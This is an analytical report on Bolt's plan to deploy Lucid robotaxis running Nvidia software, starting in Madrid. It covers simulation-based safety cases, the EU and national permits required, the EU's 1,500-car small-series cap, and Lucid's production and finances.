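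The result depends on the simulator being right almost every time. Suppose in one encounter out of 10,000, a kind of glare that the simulator doesn't reproduce affects the real cameras, and the car hits the cyclist. The true rate is then one collision per 100 million km, 33 times the limit the simulation suggested. Running another million variants wouldn't reveal the error, because all of them would leave out the same glare.

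Nvidia checks its simulator mainly by replaying real drives. Developers run a recorded drive in the simulator with the same car model, software version and sensor inputs, then compare the outcome with what happened on the road. Any difference measures the simulator's error. Topan and colleagues recommend repeating this throughout development and tracking the error separately for each safety claim, since a simulator can model braking in daylight accurately but wet cobbles at night poorly. Bolt's recordings would be valuable even if the software already drove well in Madrid, because nobody could check a simulation of the city against real drives without them.

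Comparing a simulator with real drives is least informative about crashes, where accuracy matters most. Developers have thousands of ordinary drives to compare but, ideally, no fatal crashes. They have to assume that a simulator that reproduces normal traffic and near misses also reproduces collisions. They can test part of that assumption with dummies on closed courses.

### Halos SAFE and the safety case

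Halos SAFE, which Nvidia launched in October 2026, is a framework for turning test results into an argument that a car is safe, which simulated kilometres alone do not provide. It uses shared scenarios and targets to connect simulation, tests of the software and the real computers, road trials, and monitoring of the working fleet. Potter says it is meant to let regulators trace each piece of evidence to specific tests, rather than receive only a pass or fail. The brief by Topan and colleagues describes a "Halos Safety Evaluation Framework" with the same main parts, so it is probably the best available guide to how Halos SAFE works.

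The framework starts from requirements narrow enough to test. One example in the brief allows a Level 4 car one camera error that affects a lane change per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing that a car meets this requirement takes 30,000 hours without such an error. A hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would collect those hours in a month. Another example, for city driving with a human supervisor, allows one serious conflict at a junction per 20,000 hours, which requires 60,000 hours of data. The developers can then keep only the junctions from those hours and rerun them with each new software version, which takes far less simulation than rerunning all the data.

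A safety case combines these results into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For Bolt, the main claim might be that a particular Lucid with a particular software version is safe enough to carry passengers in certain districts of Madrid below 50 km/h. Narrower claims support it, for instance that the car stops after a computer failure, that it detects pedestrians at night, and that remote staff answer a passenger's call in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an assessor can challenge any of them. Lucid has the brake tests, Nvidia has the software results, and Bolt has the cleaning and maintenance records, so none of them can write the whole argument alone.

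ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous even when nothing is broken, for example because the camera can't distinguish a grey coat from a grey wall. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should address.

A robotaxi can be safer than human drivers on average and still put one group of people at unfair risk. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which a car kills fewer people than human drivers do, but most of its victims are pedestrians in high-visibility vests, such as road workers. In Madrid the group at risk might be food couriers or people in wheelchairs. The safety case therefore needs separate results for such groups, and deliberately collected data on those that rarely appear in ordinary driving.

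TÜV Rheinland has assessed the safety planning and testing strategy for Nvidia's Level 4 system on Hyperion 10, but neither contains results on how the car drives. TÜV Rheinland also worked with Nvidia on the evaluation procedures in Halos SAFE, so a cautious authority might want a second assessor. Nvidia's own Halos inspection lab checks whether partners have integrated its safety components correctly. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* presents the lab's certificates as support for independent certification, which another body must still provide.

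### Events nobody has foreseen

Critics of simulation object that developers can only simulate what they have recorded or imagined. A million variations of the wrong-way courier scenario will not include a mattress falling from a balcony, or a religious procession that fills the street behind a band.

By the rule of three, a kind of event that never appears in 7.3 million km of recordings could still happen as often as once every 2.4 million km. A fleet of 25,000 cars could then encounter it up to 750 times a year. There may be hundreds of kinds of event too rare for the Madrid cars to have recorded.

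Another weakness is that Nvidia supplies the driving model, much of the labelling, the generated scenes and the tool that judges the explanations. Models trained on similar data may all miss the same kind of object, in which case the generator won't draw it and the labelling tool won't mark it. Developers can reduce this risk with human labels, other companies' simulators and databases of real crashes. The Halos SAFE group includes outside simulation companies such as AVL and Synopsys, but Bolt has not said whether it will use them.

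Defenders reply that the car can be safe without anyone foreseeing every event. A car that has never encountered a falling mattress can still detect something solid in its lane and brake. Classical perception and lidar help because they can register an obstacle without identifying it. The car can also slow down when its software's confidence is low, stop, and contact remote staff for advice. These methods work for strange objects, but less well when an unusual hazard looks ordinary, such as a flooded underpass that resembles a wet road.

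The rest of the reply depends on monitoring after release. Topan and colleagues treat the safety case as a document that the operator keeps revising. Engineers add unexpected events from the fleet to the tests, and the operator keeps its cars away from a street or a type of junction until the software can handle it. How quickly to expand the fleet is then a safety decision. A fleet of 500 cars would meet the event in the example above about 15 times a year instead of 750 times, though some of those first encounters will happen with a passenger in the car.

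## Where the cars go first, and what permission they need

Bolt plans to start in Madrid and then move to Germany and France. Lambert reports that the October announcement named both as the next key markets, while 凤凰网's account of Nvidia's statement mentions only Germany. Bolt does not appear to have chosen a city in either country since then, and it has given no date for carrying its first passengers anywhere.

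Before Bolt can sell rides in driverless Lucids, it needs permission to test on public roads, type approval for the car, and permission to carry paying passengers. Type approval certifies that a vehicle design may be sold and registered. News reports often call any of the three a "permit" or a "licence", but different authorities grant them, and a company can hold one without the others. In Spain, for example, the national traffic authority (DGT) authorises road tests under the ES-AV programme but doesn't license taxis.

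| Permission | Spain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on public roads | DGT (ES-AV programme) | Federal Motor Transport Authority, or KBA (Road Traffic Act, section 1i) | Transport minister (Ordinance 2016-1057, Decree 2018-211) |
| Type approval | Ministry of Industry, or another EU country's authority | KBA, or another EU country's authority | French approval authority, or another EU country's |
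| Carrying paying passengers | City for taxis, region for hire cars (in Madrid, regional Law 20/1998) | Local licensing authority (Passenger Transport Act) | Organiser of the service, after a safety assessment (Decree 2021-873) |

Germany adds a step between type approval and paid service, because a state authority must also approve the area in which the cars drive.

### Why Madrid

Bolt's Jevgeni Kabanov said the Madrid region is "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility" (quoted in Lambert). Much of that framework was unfinished in September 2025, when the regional government had received more than a hundred proposals for a future Mobility Law and was about to set up a working group on automated vehicles (Comunidad de Madrid, 2025). Its transport minister, Jorge Rodrigo, has described the region as a laboratory for tests in real traffic and promised rules that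 the government expects to allow "future deployment".

Those rules were still under debate in December 2026. El Español's opinion article *La automatización de los vehículos para el sector del taxi* (2026) discusses the region's decision to back a pilot project and calls for regulation "now", without shortcuts. So Madrid offers Bolt political support and a pilot project, but probably not yet a complete set of rules for selling driverless rides.

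On 10 September, Madrid's regional government announced that the region would be the first in Europe to have a service of autonomous cars and taxis (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026), although Zagreb had opened driverless rides to the public the month before.

Madrid is also commercially attractive. WeRide, a Chinese developer of driving systems that is preparing a service there with Uber, cites strong commuter demand, an established ride-hailing market and Spain's nearly 100 million visitors a year, according to 新浪汽车's *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照* (2026). Bolt's customers may already be using Uber's or Waymo's robotaxis by the time Bolt's cars have finished recording.

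### Spain's test programme

Madrid's clearest advantage is that Spain has a written procedure for testing automated vehicles anywhere in the country, set out in DGT's *Instruction VEH 2025/07* (2025). The procedure has three phases, which differ mainly in the number of cars and who may sit in them.

| Condition | Phase 1: controlled testing | Phase 2: extensive testing | Phase 3: pre-deployment |
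|---|---|---|---|
| Cars operating at once | Up to 3 | Up to 10 | More than 10 |
| Safety operator in the car | Always | Always | Only if the system's design requires one |
| Other occupants | Applicant's staff, technicians, mechanics | Outsiders allowed | Outsiders allowed, depending on safety evidence |
| Roads | Set routes and hours | Wherever the system is designed to drive | Wherever the system is designed to drive |
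| Insurance | €5 million | €10 million | €10 million |

A safety operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the system and takes over in an emergency. In phase 3 the operator can work remotely or, if the design allows it, may not be needed. Each phase's authorisation lasts up to two years. The company then has to renew it or apply for the next phase.

Companies may skip phases, but phase 3, the most permissive, is only for systems that have already been tested extensively or have at least partial approval. The DGT assigns all others to an earlier phase. Nvidia's software has not yet driven a Lucid robotaxi in Europe, so Bolt would most likely start its automated tests in phase 1 or 2, with a person behind the wheel.

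Bolt needs approval just to record data because the DGT generally forbids automated vehicles to use public roads without an ES-AV authorisation, even in conventional mode. The authorisation covers the period when people drive the cars conventionally to collect data for later automated driving. If Bolt's recording cars fall under phase 2, ten of them driving 200 km a day would cover 730,000 km in a year, a tenth of the distance in the earlier example of a 100-car fleet. Bolt might avoid the limit by recording with ordinary cars that carry cameras and lidar but no driving system, since the programme is for automated vehicles. The companies have not said which kind they will use.

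Evidence from other countries can shorten the process. The DGT can recognise a test authorisation from another country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) if the vehicles and tests are similar. Bolt's Luxembourg trial would help little, because it uses a Stellantis van with Pony.ai's software. Projects with a large effect on transport can also enter phases 2 and 3 by an exceptional route, and can support their case with safety data from countries outside Europe. Results from the service that Uber and Nvidia plan in California might count, but only if the vehicles and operations resemble those proposed for Spain.

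Bolt, Lucid and Nvidia could apply together. The DGT accepts a consortium if at least one member is a manufacturer, system developer, fleet operator or system integrator. A fleet operator needs an establishment in the European Economic Area, which Bolt has in Estonia. The applicant is ultimately responsible for safe operation, and the safety operator counts as the driver for all legal purposes, even when working remotely. These rules don't settle how to divide blame if the software steers into a cyclist before anyone can react. Hombrados (2026), in *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad*, lists accidents, insurance, civil liability and the effect on jobs among the doubts about the tests.

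### What the first national Level 4 permit allowed

WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO announced on 10 September 2026 that they had received Spain's first national permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles. The permit lets them map streets, check routes and test whether they are ready to operate, as Popa (2026) explains in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*. Sia (2026), in *WeRide, Uber, AVOMO secure Spain's first L4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit*, describes it as a permit for "operating" such vehicles, which could suggest a taxi service. The companies are starting with 20 of WeRide's GXR vans, each with a specialist on board to supervise.

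The vans were on the road within days. *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta* (Lamor, 2026) reports that about 20 were driving in an area of roughly 25 square kilometres between Alcobendas, a town just north of Madrid, and the city's Hortaleza district. They were recording signs, road layouts and the behaviour of other drivers, much as Bolt plans to do in 2027. The DGT warned that it would take a long time to reach a commercial service.

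The companies hope to be much faster. In September they expected to open a commercial service by the end of 2026, provided they finished preparing and met the regulatory requirements. 新浪汽车 reports that they intend to run it under the same ES-AV programme and to extend fully driverless service to central Madrid as they reach their operating targets. The first paying passengers might therefore still share the van with a safety operator. This would usefully test the booking app and pick-up points, but it would not yet be the kind of robotaxi service Bolt is planning.

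Neither Popa nor 新浪汽车 reports which ES-AV phase the permit is for. The "first phase" they both mention is the first stage of the companies' own plan. Twenty cars operating at once would exceed the phase 2 limit, so the permit may be for phase 3, where a safety operator is not always compulsory. The companies could also stay within the phase 2 limit by holding 20 authorised cars and operating only ten at a time.

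Tesla already had an ES-AV authorisation for 19 cars across Spain, valid until November 2027, according to EVMagz. WeRide's claim to the first Level 4 permit can still be correct, because Tesla's driver-assistance system requires constant human supervision.

Waymo joined them on 20 October, when it announced that Madrid would be its first Spanish market, with the first rides planned for 2027, and the DGT has authorised 16 of its cars for testing, according to Luis A. (2026), in *Madrid se prepara para los robotaxis*. The tests by Waymo and Uber cover Madrid, Getafe and Alcobendas. Herrera Nieto (2026), in *Robotaxis sin conductor llegan a Madrid, Getafe y Alcobendas*, calls the cars "driverless", but the vans Lamor describes had drivers.

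*Robotaxis en Madrid* (Rueda, 2026) reports that the region authorised an initial deployment of up to 100 test vehicles. This is hard to reconcile with the two authorisations that Luis A. describes, which cover 36 cars. Road tests are also authorised by the DGT, not the region. The figure of 100 may be a ceiling for the regional pilot project, but no other report confirms it.

### Permission to carry paying passengers

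A test authorisation lets Bolt put people in the car under certain conditions. The rules for the three ES-AV phases don't mention fares, which belong to a different branch of law.

The city of Madrid issues taxi licences under regional rules (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, *Proyecto de Ordenanza por la que se modifica la Ordenanza Reguladora*, 2025). App-based services such as Bolt's usually operate under a different category, known in Spain as VTC, which covers the hire of a vehicle *with a driver*. According to Comunidad de Madrid's summary of Article 14 quater of regional Law 20/1998, only authorisation holders may provide VTC services in the city, and they must meet conditions for both vehicles and drivers. The region amended the detailed VTC rules in July 2026 (Comunidad de Madrid, *Decreto 59/2026, de 1 de julio*, 2026).

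A robotaxi fits neither category well. If a condition requires the driver to hold a certain licence or pass an exam, a car without a driver can't meet it. The region could treat the remote operator as the driver, exempt a few cars for a pilot project, or create a new category in the Mobility Law. An exemption would be quickest, but a company is unlikely to buy thousands of cars for a pilot that the region can end. A new category would give Bolt more certainty but take longer, partly because taxi owners, who have paid for their licences, have good reason to oppose unlimited competition from cars that don't have to stop for a driver's breaks.

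German law is more complete. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows Level 4 cars in regular operation, not only in tests. Under section 1e, the KBA grants an operating permit for the vehicle, and the responsible state authority approves the area where it will drive. A qualified person, called the technical supervisor, must be able to switch the system off remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes when it gets stuck. If Bolt chose Hamburg and then Munich, it could reuse the vehicle permit but would need approval for the area in Munich.

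Bolt would also need a licence under Germany's Passenger Transport Act, usually from a local authority. The act has different rules for taxis, hire cars and pooled rides. A hire car normally has to return to its base after a trip unless it has received another booking. A robotaxi under this rule could drive more kilometres empty, which would raise the cost of each paid kilometre. Taxis may wait for passengers on the street, but their fares are regulated and many cities limit the number of taxi licences.

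France regulates driverless passenger services as whole transport systems. Ordinance 2021-443 and Decree 2021-873 allow them on routes or in zones defined in advance, and require people who can intervene remotely. An approved independent body assesses the safety of the vehicles, roads and control room together. The organiser of the service, often a public transport authority, then decides whether it can open. This arrangement suits a shuttle between a station and a hospital, but may be less suited to a ride-hailing operator that wants to cover a whole city and add streets every month, because a larger zone gives the assessor more to examine.

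French hire-car drivers must hold a professional card, so Bolt probably couldn't just add robotaxis to its existing business there. Germany has more detailed rules for regular operation, which may be one reason both Lambert and 凤凰网 name it as a next market, though Bolt has not given its reasons.

### How the EU approves a driving system

Type approval is the only permission that Lucid, as the manufacturer, can obtain once for the whole EU. Lucid would apply to the authority of one member state, and the others would have to accept the certificate. Spanish proposals from December 2024, *Modificacion Reglamento General Circulacion y Reglamento General Vehiculos conduccion automatizada* (2024), state that as vehicles take over the driver's tasks, their technical requirements should be the same across the EU.

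Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets these requirements for Level 4 cars. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points, and automated parking. Bolt's taxis belong in the first group. The regulation also covers "dual mode" vehicles, which a person can also drive, so Lucid could seek approval for either a modified Cosmos with a steering wheel or a two-seater without one.

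To get approval, Lucid would first describe the system and its operating domain, and show how the car responds to faults and to leaving that domain. The authority, or a technical service working for it, then audits the company's safety management, including how it handles software updates and reports of problems. It also tests the car on a track and on public roads in situations such as a pedestrian crossing or another car cutting in. Lucid can use simulation for situations too rare or dangerous to stage, but must show that its simulator is accurate enough. After approval, Lucid must keep reporting safety-related events.

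Under the regulation, manufacturers are to set a target for acceptable risk, with one death per 10 million hours of operation given as an example. That is the less demanding end of the range that Topan and colleagues give. A fleet of 1,500 taxis, each driving 80,000 km a year at 20 km/h, would need five years without a death to show from road driving alone that it meets this target. The authority therefore has to base its first decision mainly on tests, simulation and the quality of the safety case.

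Even then Bolt couldn't start carrying passengers. The regulation leaves traffic rules and local transport services to the member states, so Spain could accept a car approved in Germany and still keep it out of central Madrid.

### The limit of 1,500 cars a year

The EU approves these vehicles under its small-series procedure, which caps how many vehicles of one type companies may register each year. The cap for passenger cars, in Annex V to Regulation (EU) 2018/858, is 1,500 per type per year across the whole EU. At that rate a single type would take

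*25,000 ÷ 1,500 = 16.7 years*

to reach the planned fleet, or nearly 17 years from the first registration.

The cap applies to the type of vehicle, not to the operator. If Lucid sold the same taxi to a second European company, the two companies would have to share the 1,500. Bolt's cars from Stellantis would count separately. Cars that Lucid sold to private customers would count toward the cap only if they had the same approval as the taxis. An ordinary Cosmos driven by a person can have a normal approval, which has no limit on numbers.

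Lucid might obtain approval for more than one type. A two-seat taxi would clearly differ from the Cosmos, and two types would allow 3,000 cars a year. The Cosmos and the Earth might not count as separate types, because they share nearly all their parts and the definition of a type depends partly on the main structure of the body. A second type would also need more tests, so Bolt would be paying for an extra model chiefly to stay within a limit on registrations.

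Another possibility is Article 39 of the same regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. A national authority can grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and the European Commission then decides whether it can apply across the EU. But it is harder to argue that no existing rules fit now that the EU has rules for Level 4 taxis, and the Commission can also limit the number of vehicles an exemption covers. Cars in Britain or Switzerland would fall outside the EU cap, though Bolt would have to meet those countries' requirements.

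Bolt's best hope is that the EU removes the cap. The Commission intended small-series approval as a first step, with rules for unlimited production to follow. Three items in GA-P's *Automocion n.o 30* (2026), a Spanish law firm's newsletter from April, concern the same area of law:

- a proposal to amend several EU regulations, including 2018/858, which contains the cap, and 2019/2144, the general vehicle safety law on which the Level 4 rules depend
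- a draft delegated regulation updating the approval of complete vehicles
- a United Nations announcement of global rules for automated vehicles.

None of the three titles mentions small series, so they give little reason to expect a higher limit. The proposal to amend the regulations also needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. UN rules could help manufacturers prepare one set of evidence for many countries, but they wouldn't help Lucid register more than 1,500 taxis until the EU had fitted them into its own approval system.

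The cap makes little difference to the work in Madrid, where Bolt will need at most a few hundred cars for years, but it matters much more to the decision to invest in the fleet. Lucid would be reluctant to build a production line for thousands of European robotaxis a year if it could register only 1,500, and Bolt would have to spread the cost of depots, software and remote staff over fewer cars.

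### How long other companies have taken

The other European launches give a rough idea of the time needed, but companies seldom report separately how long the regulator took and how long their own engineers took.

| Place | Companies | Stage reported in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | Verne, Pony.ai, Uber | Driverless rides for the public since August |
| Madrid | WeRide, Uber, AVOMO | Supervised tests, commercial service expected by the end of 2026 |
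| Madrid | Waymo | 16 test cars authorised, first rides planned for 2027 |
| Munich | Waymo | Testing, launch in Germany planned for late 2027 |
| Zurich | WeRide, Uber | Public service planned for 2026 |

Verne's launch in Zagreb shows that a driverless service is possible in the EU under current law. Verne presented its robotaxi in June 2024 with a plan to open in 2026, and the first driverless rides took place about two years after that presentation. Its path was unusually favourable because Verne is a local company and was preparing a service in one medium-sized city. The launch shows that a small service can get permission, but it is weaker evidence that a fleet of thousands could.

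Waymo's plan for Germany is a closer comparison with Bolt's, since Waymo is also bringing an American-developed system to a large European city. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that Waymo was testing in Munich and planned to launch in late 2027. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver in the US for years, and it still plans to spend more than a year between tests and service. Bolt will start with a new car and software that has no comparable record, so it would be surprising if it needed less time.

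WeRide's timetable in Madrid looks much shorter. It announced its plans with Uber in June 2026, received the test permit in September and expected to carry paying passengers by December. If WeRide keeps to that schedule, it will show that the DGT and the region can act within months when a safety operator stays in the car, but Bolt would learn less about how long they need to approve cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

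Arranging insurance also takes time. Browning reported in September that Waymo had partnered with the insurer Allianz ahead of its European launch. Bolt will need similar cover, and an insurer will have little to base a price on until Nvidia's software has driven many kilometres in a Lucid.

Bolt may benefit from arriving later. By the time it applies for a paid service in Madrid, the region may already have decided how to license driverless cars, because Waymo and Uber need an answer first. In Germany, the KBA and the authorities in Munich will have gained experience with Waymo's application. But if one of these early services has a serious accident, regulators could tighten the conditions for everyone, including Bolt.

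## The timetable and the path to 25,000 cars

The only date Bolt has given for its Lucid programme is 2027, when cars are due to start recording data in Madrid. It has published no date for reaching 25,000 cars and no interim fleet targets. Most of the other dates in the table concern Lucid's cars and factory or Bolt's work with other carmakers.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2026 | Lucid and Bolt announce the plan | Done |
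| 21 October 2026 | Bolt chooses Nvidia's software and Madrid | Done |
| First quarter of 2027 | Lucid gives exact production and launch dates for its Midsize cars | Planned |
| Early 2027 | Lucid opens its new Saudi factory | Planned |
| 2027, month undisclosed | Data collection starts in Madrid | Planned, needs approval |
| Second half of 2027 | Lucid starts building the Cosmos, the first Midsize car | Planned, delayed from late 2026 |
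| 2028 at the earliest | First autonomous cars on the Midsize platform, according to Lucid's chief executive, Silvio Napoli | Planned |
| 2029 | Saudi factory reaches its full capacity of 150,000 cars a year | Planned |
| 2029 | Production starts on Stellantis's Level 4 vehicles for Bolt | Planned |
| 2035 | Bolt has 100,000 automated vehicles of all makes on its platform | Planned |
| No date | Bolt's first firm order with Lucid | Undisclosed |
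| No date | First paying passengers in a driverless Lucid in Europe | Undisclosed |
| No date | Any interim fleet size | Undisclosed |
| No date | 25,000 Lucid cars in service | Undisclosed |

The 2028 date is the least well supported. It comes from 凤凰网's *Lucid押注自动驾驶“翻身”* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press. Napoli reportedly said that Lucid planned to release its first autonomous cars in 2028 at the earliest, on the platform for its mass-market models. Cailian doesn't name the interview or event where he said this, and the Reuters report in Claims Journal doesn't mention 2028. Napoli can't have meant every Lucid, because the Gravity robotaxi was already driving itself in California under supervision.

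The Gravity is a rough guide to how long it takes to turn a finished car into a taxi service. Lucid was already building it for private customers when Uber announced its programme in July 2025, and paid trips are now due in the first quarter of 2027, 18 to 20 months later. If Bolt needed the same time from the start of Cosmos production, its first paid trips would come in 2029. Bolt could be faster, because Lucid plans to prepare the robotaxi version while still developing the ordinary car, or slower, because Nvidia's software has been used less without a driver than Nuro's. Any Midsize robotaxis that Lucid builds in 2028 will probably be test cars.

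### Why the first Midsize car is late

Lucid planned to show the Cosmos in the summer of 2026 and launch it before the end of the year. In August it moved the start of volume production to the second half of 2027, WardsAuto reports, a delay of roughly six months to a year. It announced the change with an "operating reset", a programme of cost cuts meant to improve its cash flow by $1.4 billion.

The timing suggests that money was at least part of the reason. A new car costs a carmaker the most just before launch, when the company has to pay for tools, parts and staff but has no sales from the car yet. Launching later lets Lucid postpone some of this spending, but it also delays the income.

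Potter reports in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser* that Lucid was still testing and validating the Midsize cars in the third quarter, and that pilot production had entered its final phase by November. In pilot production, a carmaker builds a small number of cars with the tools and methods it will use in full production, to find parts that don't fit and steps that take too long. Lucid repeated the 2027 date on its November earnings call, so the schedule held between August and November.

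The delay affects the recording in Madrid, which could start with another car, less than the tests that follow. Engineers have to adapt Nvidia's software to how a Midsize car brakes and steers, and they can do only part of that work on prototypes, whose brakes and software may still change. If the Cosmos is delayed again, the first robotaxis will probably be delayed too.

### Lucid's finances

Lucid's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $350 million, about 12% less than analysts had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). Lucid had built fewer cars so that it could sell the ones in stock. Lucid (2026) announced on 9 November that it had used 30% less cash than in the previous quarter. But its debts and preferred shares together exceeded its assets by $2.1 billion.

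In the second quarter, Lucid lost $1.03 billion on revenue of $405 million, according to Just Auto's *lucid rolls out operational reset*. It delivered 3,953 cars, so it lost about $260,000 per car. Cailian's statement that Lucid loses hundreds of thousands of dollars on each car probably rests on a similar calculation. The loss includes the cost of developing the Midsize platform, which Lucid would have to pay even if it sold no cars that quarter, so the per-car figure doesn't show what building one more Gravity would cost.

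Lucid depends on outside money to cover these losses. Its main backer and largest shareholder is Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). PIF has increased a loan to Lucid by $1.75 billion, which Lucid can draw in parts as needed. With this loan, Lucid has $3.75 billion in liquidity (cash, similar assets and unused credit), which it expects to last into the fourth quarter of 2027.

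Without the increase, liquidity would have been $2.0 billion, down from $3.0 billion at the end of June. If liquidity kept falling by $1 billion a quarter, the $3.75 billion would run out around September 2027. Lucid's forecast therefore seems to depend on continued spending cuts while the company prepares to launch a new model and open a factory.

Even on that forecast, Lucid would run out of money before the first autonomous Midsize car arrives. It would start selling the Cosmos only months, or perhaps weeks, before it needed new funds. Selling shares to raise them would heavily dilute existing shareholders. The stock market valued the company at $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion in late October and early November, so raising $1 billion at that price would increase the number of shares by at least 70%. PIF is the likelier source, because it has already invested a great deal in Lucid and the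 factory serves Saudi Arabia's plan to build a car industry. But relying on PIF makes Bolt's supply of cars depend on one state fund's willingness to keep investing.

In July there were reports that the consulting firm AlixPartners was helping Lucid consider bankruptcy or a buyout that would take it private. Lucid denied them, and Napoli said he had hired the firm to help with a turnaround plan. Lucid expects its US job cuts, announced in June, to save $158 million a year. It also named four priorities for its remaining money: the cash plan, the robotaxi programme with Uber and Nuro, the Saudi factory and the Midsize cars. The Bolt agreement came later and isn't on the list, but the cuts have so far spared the factory and the Midsize cars, which Bolt needs most.

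Napoli called the Bolt deal a very important step financially. Holloway reported that the agreement contains no firm order, so for now its financial importance can only be its effect on investors' confidence.

### Factory capacity

Lucid built 2,954 cars in the third quarter of 2026, 38% fewer than in the second, and delivered 3,806, according to *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026). At that rate, it would need more than two years to build 25,000 cars, even if it built none for other customers.

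Demand is currently the main limit. In March, Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, said in a statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP that he expected "scaling Gravity" to drive the company's near-term progress. Three months later, Lucid cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory. It could presumably build more cars there if it had buyers.

Lucid is relying on its Saudi factory, AMP-2, to build the Midsize cars. The site currently assembles cars from parts that Lucid makes in the US. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in August that Lucid was installing the equipment to make whole cars there, including the body, paint and final assembly lines. Officials had earlier said that output would rise gradually in 2027 and 2028 and reach 150,000 cars a year in 2029, mostly for export.

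A factory of that size could build 25,000 cars in two months, so if AMP-2 opens as planned, factory capacity is unlikely to limit Bolt's supply. Lucid, however, has to find buyers for 150,000 cars a year, about ten times what it sells now. Napoli said the Bolt deal would help increase production in Saudi Arabia. Bolt's orders would help Lucid most if they came early, while the factory is still underused, but Bolt has good reasons to order few cars until the software works.

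New factories also rarely reach full speed on schedule. Workers have to learn the job, suppliers deliver late, and inspectors find paint or welding faults that stop the line. A slow start would hardly affect a first batch of 100 robotaxis unless Lucid gave private buyers priority. Lucid might do so because each early Cosmos sold to a private buyer brings in money at once, while the robotaxi version needs extra parts and separate checks.

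### An illustrative path to 2035

Bolt's target for 2035 is 100,000 automated vehicles, and Lambert reports that the company calls the Lucid fleet "a major step" towards it. The 25,000 Lucids would make up a quarter of that total, so it is reasonable to assume the same date for both, but Bolt has not linked the Lucid cars to 2035.

Suppose that Lucid delivers 100 robotaxis in 2028 and twice as many in each following year. After *n* years the total is

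*100 × (2ⁿ − 1)*

Deliveries from 2028 to 2035 add up to 25,500 cars. The last column shows the total if all the cars are of one type and registered in the EU, and the EU keeps its small-series limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type.

| Year | Cars delivered | Total | Total with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2029 | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| 2030 | 400 | 700 | 700 |
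| 2031 | 800 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2032 | 1,600 | 3,100 | 3,000 |
| 2033 | 3,200 | 6,300 | 4,500 |
| 2034 | 6,400 | 12,700 | 6,000 |
| 2035 | 12,800 | 25,500 | 7,500 |

Half of the cars arrive in the last year. Deliveries pass the limit of 1,500 cars a year in 2032, so the limit would not affect Bolt for the first four years but would then quickly become the main obstacle. Under the limit, Bolt would have 7,500 cars by the end of 2035 and would receive the 25,000th in 2047.

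By then most of the earlier cars would be scrap. If a taxi lasts five years, as in the earlier cost example, a company that can register 1,500 a year can never have more than 7,500 on the road, because after five years each new car only replaces an old one. If the cars lasted ten years, the maximum would be 15,000. In either case, Bolt could not reach 25,000 cars of one type.

Even without the limit, retirements would slightly reduce the number of cars in service. The 700 cars delivered from 2028 to 2030 would reach the end of their five years by the end of 2035, leaving 24,800 in service. Bolt says it aims to "deploy at least 25,000" cars, which could mean either all the cars it ever puts on the road or the number in service at one time. The second target is harder to reach, and the difference between the two would grow if Bolt needs longer than 2035.

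If deliveries double each year, starting with 100 cars in 2029 instead of 2028 cuts the total by the end of 2035 from 25,500 to 12,700. To make up for the lost year, Bolt would have to multiply its deliveries by about 2.3 each year. If it started with 500 cars in 2028, deliveries would need to grow by only about 50% a year. But 500 cars is a lot for software that has not yet carried a passenger in Europe, and if they shared a fault, Bolt would have to take 500 cars off the road instead of 100.

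Doubling every year is fast, but Waymo went from about 50,000 paid trips a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. By then it had been developing its driving system for 15 years and had already carried passengers without a driver in several cities. Waymo's growth shows what is possible once the system works, but Bolt's path assumes that expansion begins with the first cars.

### What Bolt would have to pay

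The 25,000 cars would cost $1.25 billion at $50,000 each, which is close to Lucid's planned starting price for private buyers in the US. A large customer can usually negotiate a discount, but Bolt needs backup parts that the cheapest Cosmos may not have, and European taxes and shipping could raise the price.

The $1.25 billion doesn't include sensors, computers or depots. If the driving system added $30,000 per car, as assumed earlier for the cost per kilometre, the total would rise to $2.0 billion. A parking space with a slow charger might cost another $5,000 per car, or $125 million for the fleet, excluding land rent and cleaners' wages.

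On the illustrative path, at $80,000 for a car with its driving system, Bolt would pay $8 million in 2028, $64 million in 2031 and just over $1 billion in 2035. The small early payments would let Bolt begin without knowing how it will pay for the whole fleet, and by 2032 it would have some evidence of what a robotaxi earns. The slow start is worse for Lucid. At $50,000 per car, it would receive $35 million from Bolt by the end of 2030, about a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Bolt's orders wouldn't be enough to keep Lucid going this decade, so the company has to survive on sales to private customers, Uber's order and PIF's money.

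Bolt has said it intends to own the fleet but does not appear to have said where the money will come from. Cailian reports that neither company disclosed financial terms or when Bolt would start ordering. Bolt raised €628 million from investors in January 2022, in one of its largest funding rounds. The same amount would pay for roughly half of the cars, excluding their driving systems.

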